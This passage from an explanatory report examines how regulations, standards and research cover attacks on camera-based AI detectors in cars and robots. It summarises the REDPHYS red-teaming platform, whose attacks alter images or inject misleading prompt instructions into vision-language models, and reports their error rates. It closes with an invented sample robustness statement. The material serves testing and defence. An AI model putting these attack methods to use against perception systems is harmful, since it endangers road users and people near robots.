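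These requirements do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some in biometrics and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. Those standards could still specify tests with damaged sensor data.

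Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to cars. The amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), limits which provisions apply to certain groups of regulated products. Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, explains that only some of the Act applies directly to AI in type-approved vehicles. Instead, the European Union has to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain detailed rules on vehicle safety. According to Cooley, the amendment also moved machinery to a similar arrangement, which is relevant to camera-guided industrial robots.

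| Document | Force | Deliberate sensor interference | Model evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNECE's Regulation 10 | Vehicle approval | Radio immunity in general | Not its subject |
| UNECE's Regulation 155 | Vehicle approval | Named, with mostly unsuitable protections | Not mentioned |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Industry standard | Depends on the manufacturer's analysis | Depends on the manufacturer's analysis |
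| NHTSA's guidance | Voluntary | Named, including camera blinding | Named as machine-learning false positives |
| NIST's taxonomy | Voluntary | Fits the definition of evasion, but is not among the physical examples | Named |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Law, not yet applicable | Covered only by general wording | Named |

A manufacturer could plausibly follow all six and still never run its detector on frames from a camera under interference. It could test the camera's radio immunity, list sensor interference in its risk assessment, and test the detector separately with digital adversarial examples.

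### Red-teaming platforms

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) presents a platform for red-teaming models that interpret physical scenes, which means deliberately attacking them to find their weaknesses. Its 12 methods alter stored images, add an image containing misleading text or add instructions to the prompt. None of them injects signals into a sensor, and the platform's "injection" category refers to misleading instructions.

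The researchers tested 13 vision-language models on 832 questions about images from areas such as driving and robot manipulation, and measured how often the models answered wrongly under attack. The models were wrong 32.9% of the time without an attack, so the 54.6% success rate reported for the best bounded change to an image includes only about 22 extra percentage points of error. Adding instructions to the prompt raised the error rate to 64.8%, while a method that confined its changes to small, physically plausible regions resulted in a rate of 33.0%. The results differ so much between methods that none of these rates can replace a test of injected signals.

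Lou and colleagues designed the platform so that others can add methods, provided they state which inputs the attacker controls and what access the attacker has. A team could add recorded frames with missing rows or simulated laser stripes. This would meet the second level of requirement but wouldn't replace a bench test, because the models would still receive stored images.

The platform also includes agents, which are models that can use software tools, for example to enlarge part of a picture or estimate depth. These tools examine the same attacked image as the model, so they are no substitute for a second sensor. They reduced errors for some attacks, but for others, enlarging the picture gave the false detail more influence.

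*Phantom Menace* already simulates six attacks on robot cameras, so the software for such tests exists. But researchers still tend to treat sensor attacks, such as spoofing and jamming, separately from adversarial attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the two separately. Its section on cameras has headings for adversarial attacks and backdoors (hidden triggers in a model), but none for sensor attacks.

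### A sample robustness statement

Suppose a company sells an object detector for a forward-facing car camera. A fair statement about its robustness could read as follows, with invented figures:

> The developer tested version 4 of the detector on pictures from one model of CMOS camera, not in a complete car. No test scene appeared in the training data. The detector found the vehicle ahead in 90% of 600 clean frames from 60 street scenes. This fell to 55% when a white-box search changed each colour value by up to 4/255, and a stronger search could find more failures. The detector found the vehicle in 70% of 600 frames of the same scenes recorded under radio interference that removed rows. It found the vehicle in 74% of frames with simulated laser stripes, but the developer has not compared these stripes with real ones from this camera. The tests did not cover glare, pulsed light, blur caused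 by sound, other effects of radio interference, injected signals combined with printed patches, or attackers who adapt an injected signal to this detector. The results do not apply to other cameras or show how a car would respond, so the car's manufacturer needs to test both.

The statement uses one measure throughout because the choice of measure can change the result. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. In Zhang and colleagues' rainbow study, one detector's precision rose under interference even though it missed more objects, so reporting only precision would have made interference appear to improve the detector.

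The number of scenes is as important as the number of frames. If all 600 frames were independent, the margin of error for the 70% figure would be about 4 percentage points either way. Frames from the same scene are very similar, however, and with 60 independent scenes the margin is closer to

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 60) ≈ 12 percentage points.

The results for lost rows and simulated stripes, 70% and 74%, are therefore too close to show which does more harm.

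The developer would have to repeat the tests after changing the detector, and the results might no longer hold if the manufacturer changed the camera or its image processing. A public statement could also help an attacker choose a method. Publishing the types of damage and the results but keeping the exact signal settings confidential would limit this risk and still let buyers see what the tests covered.
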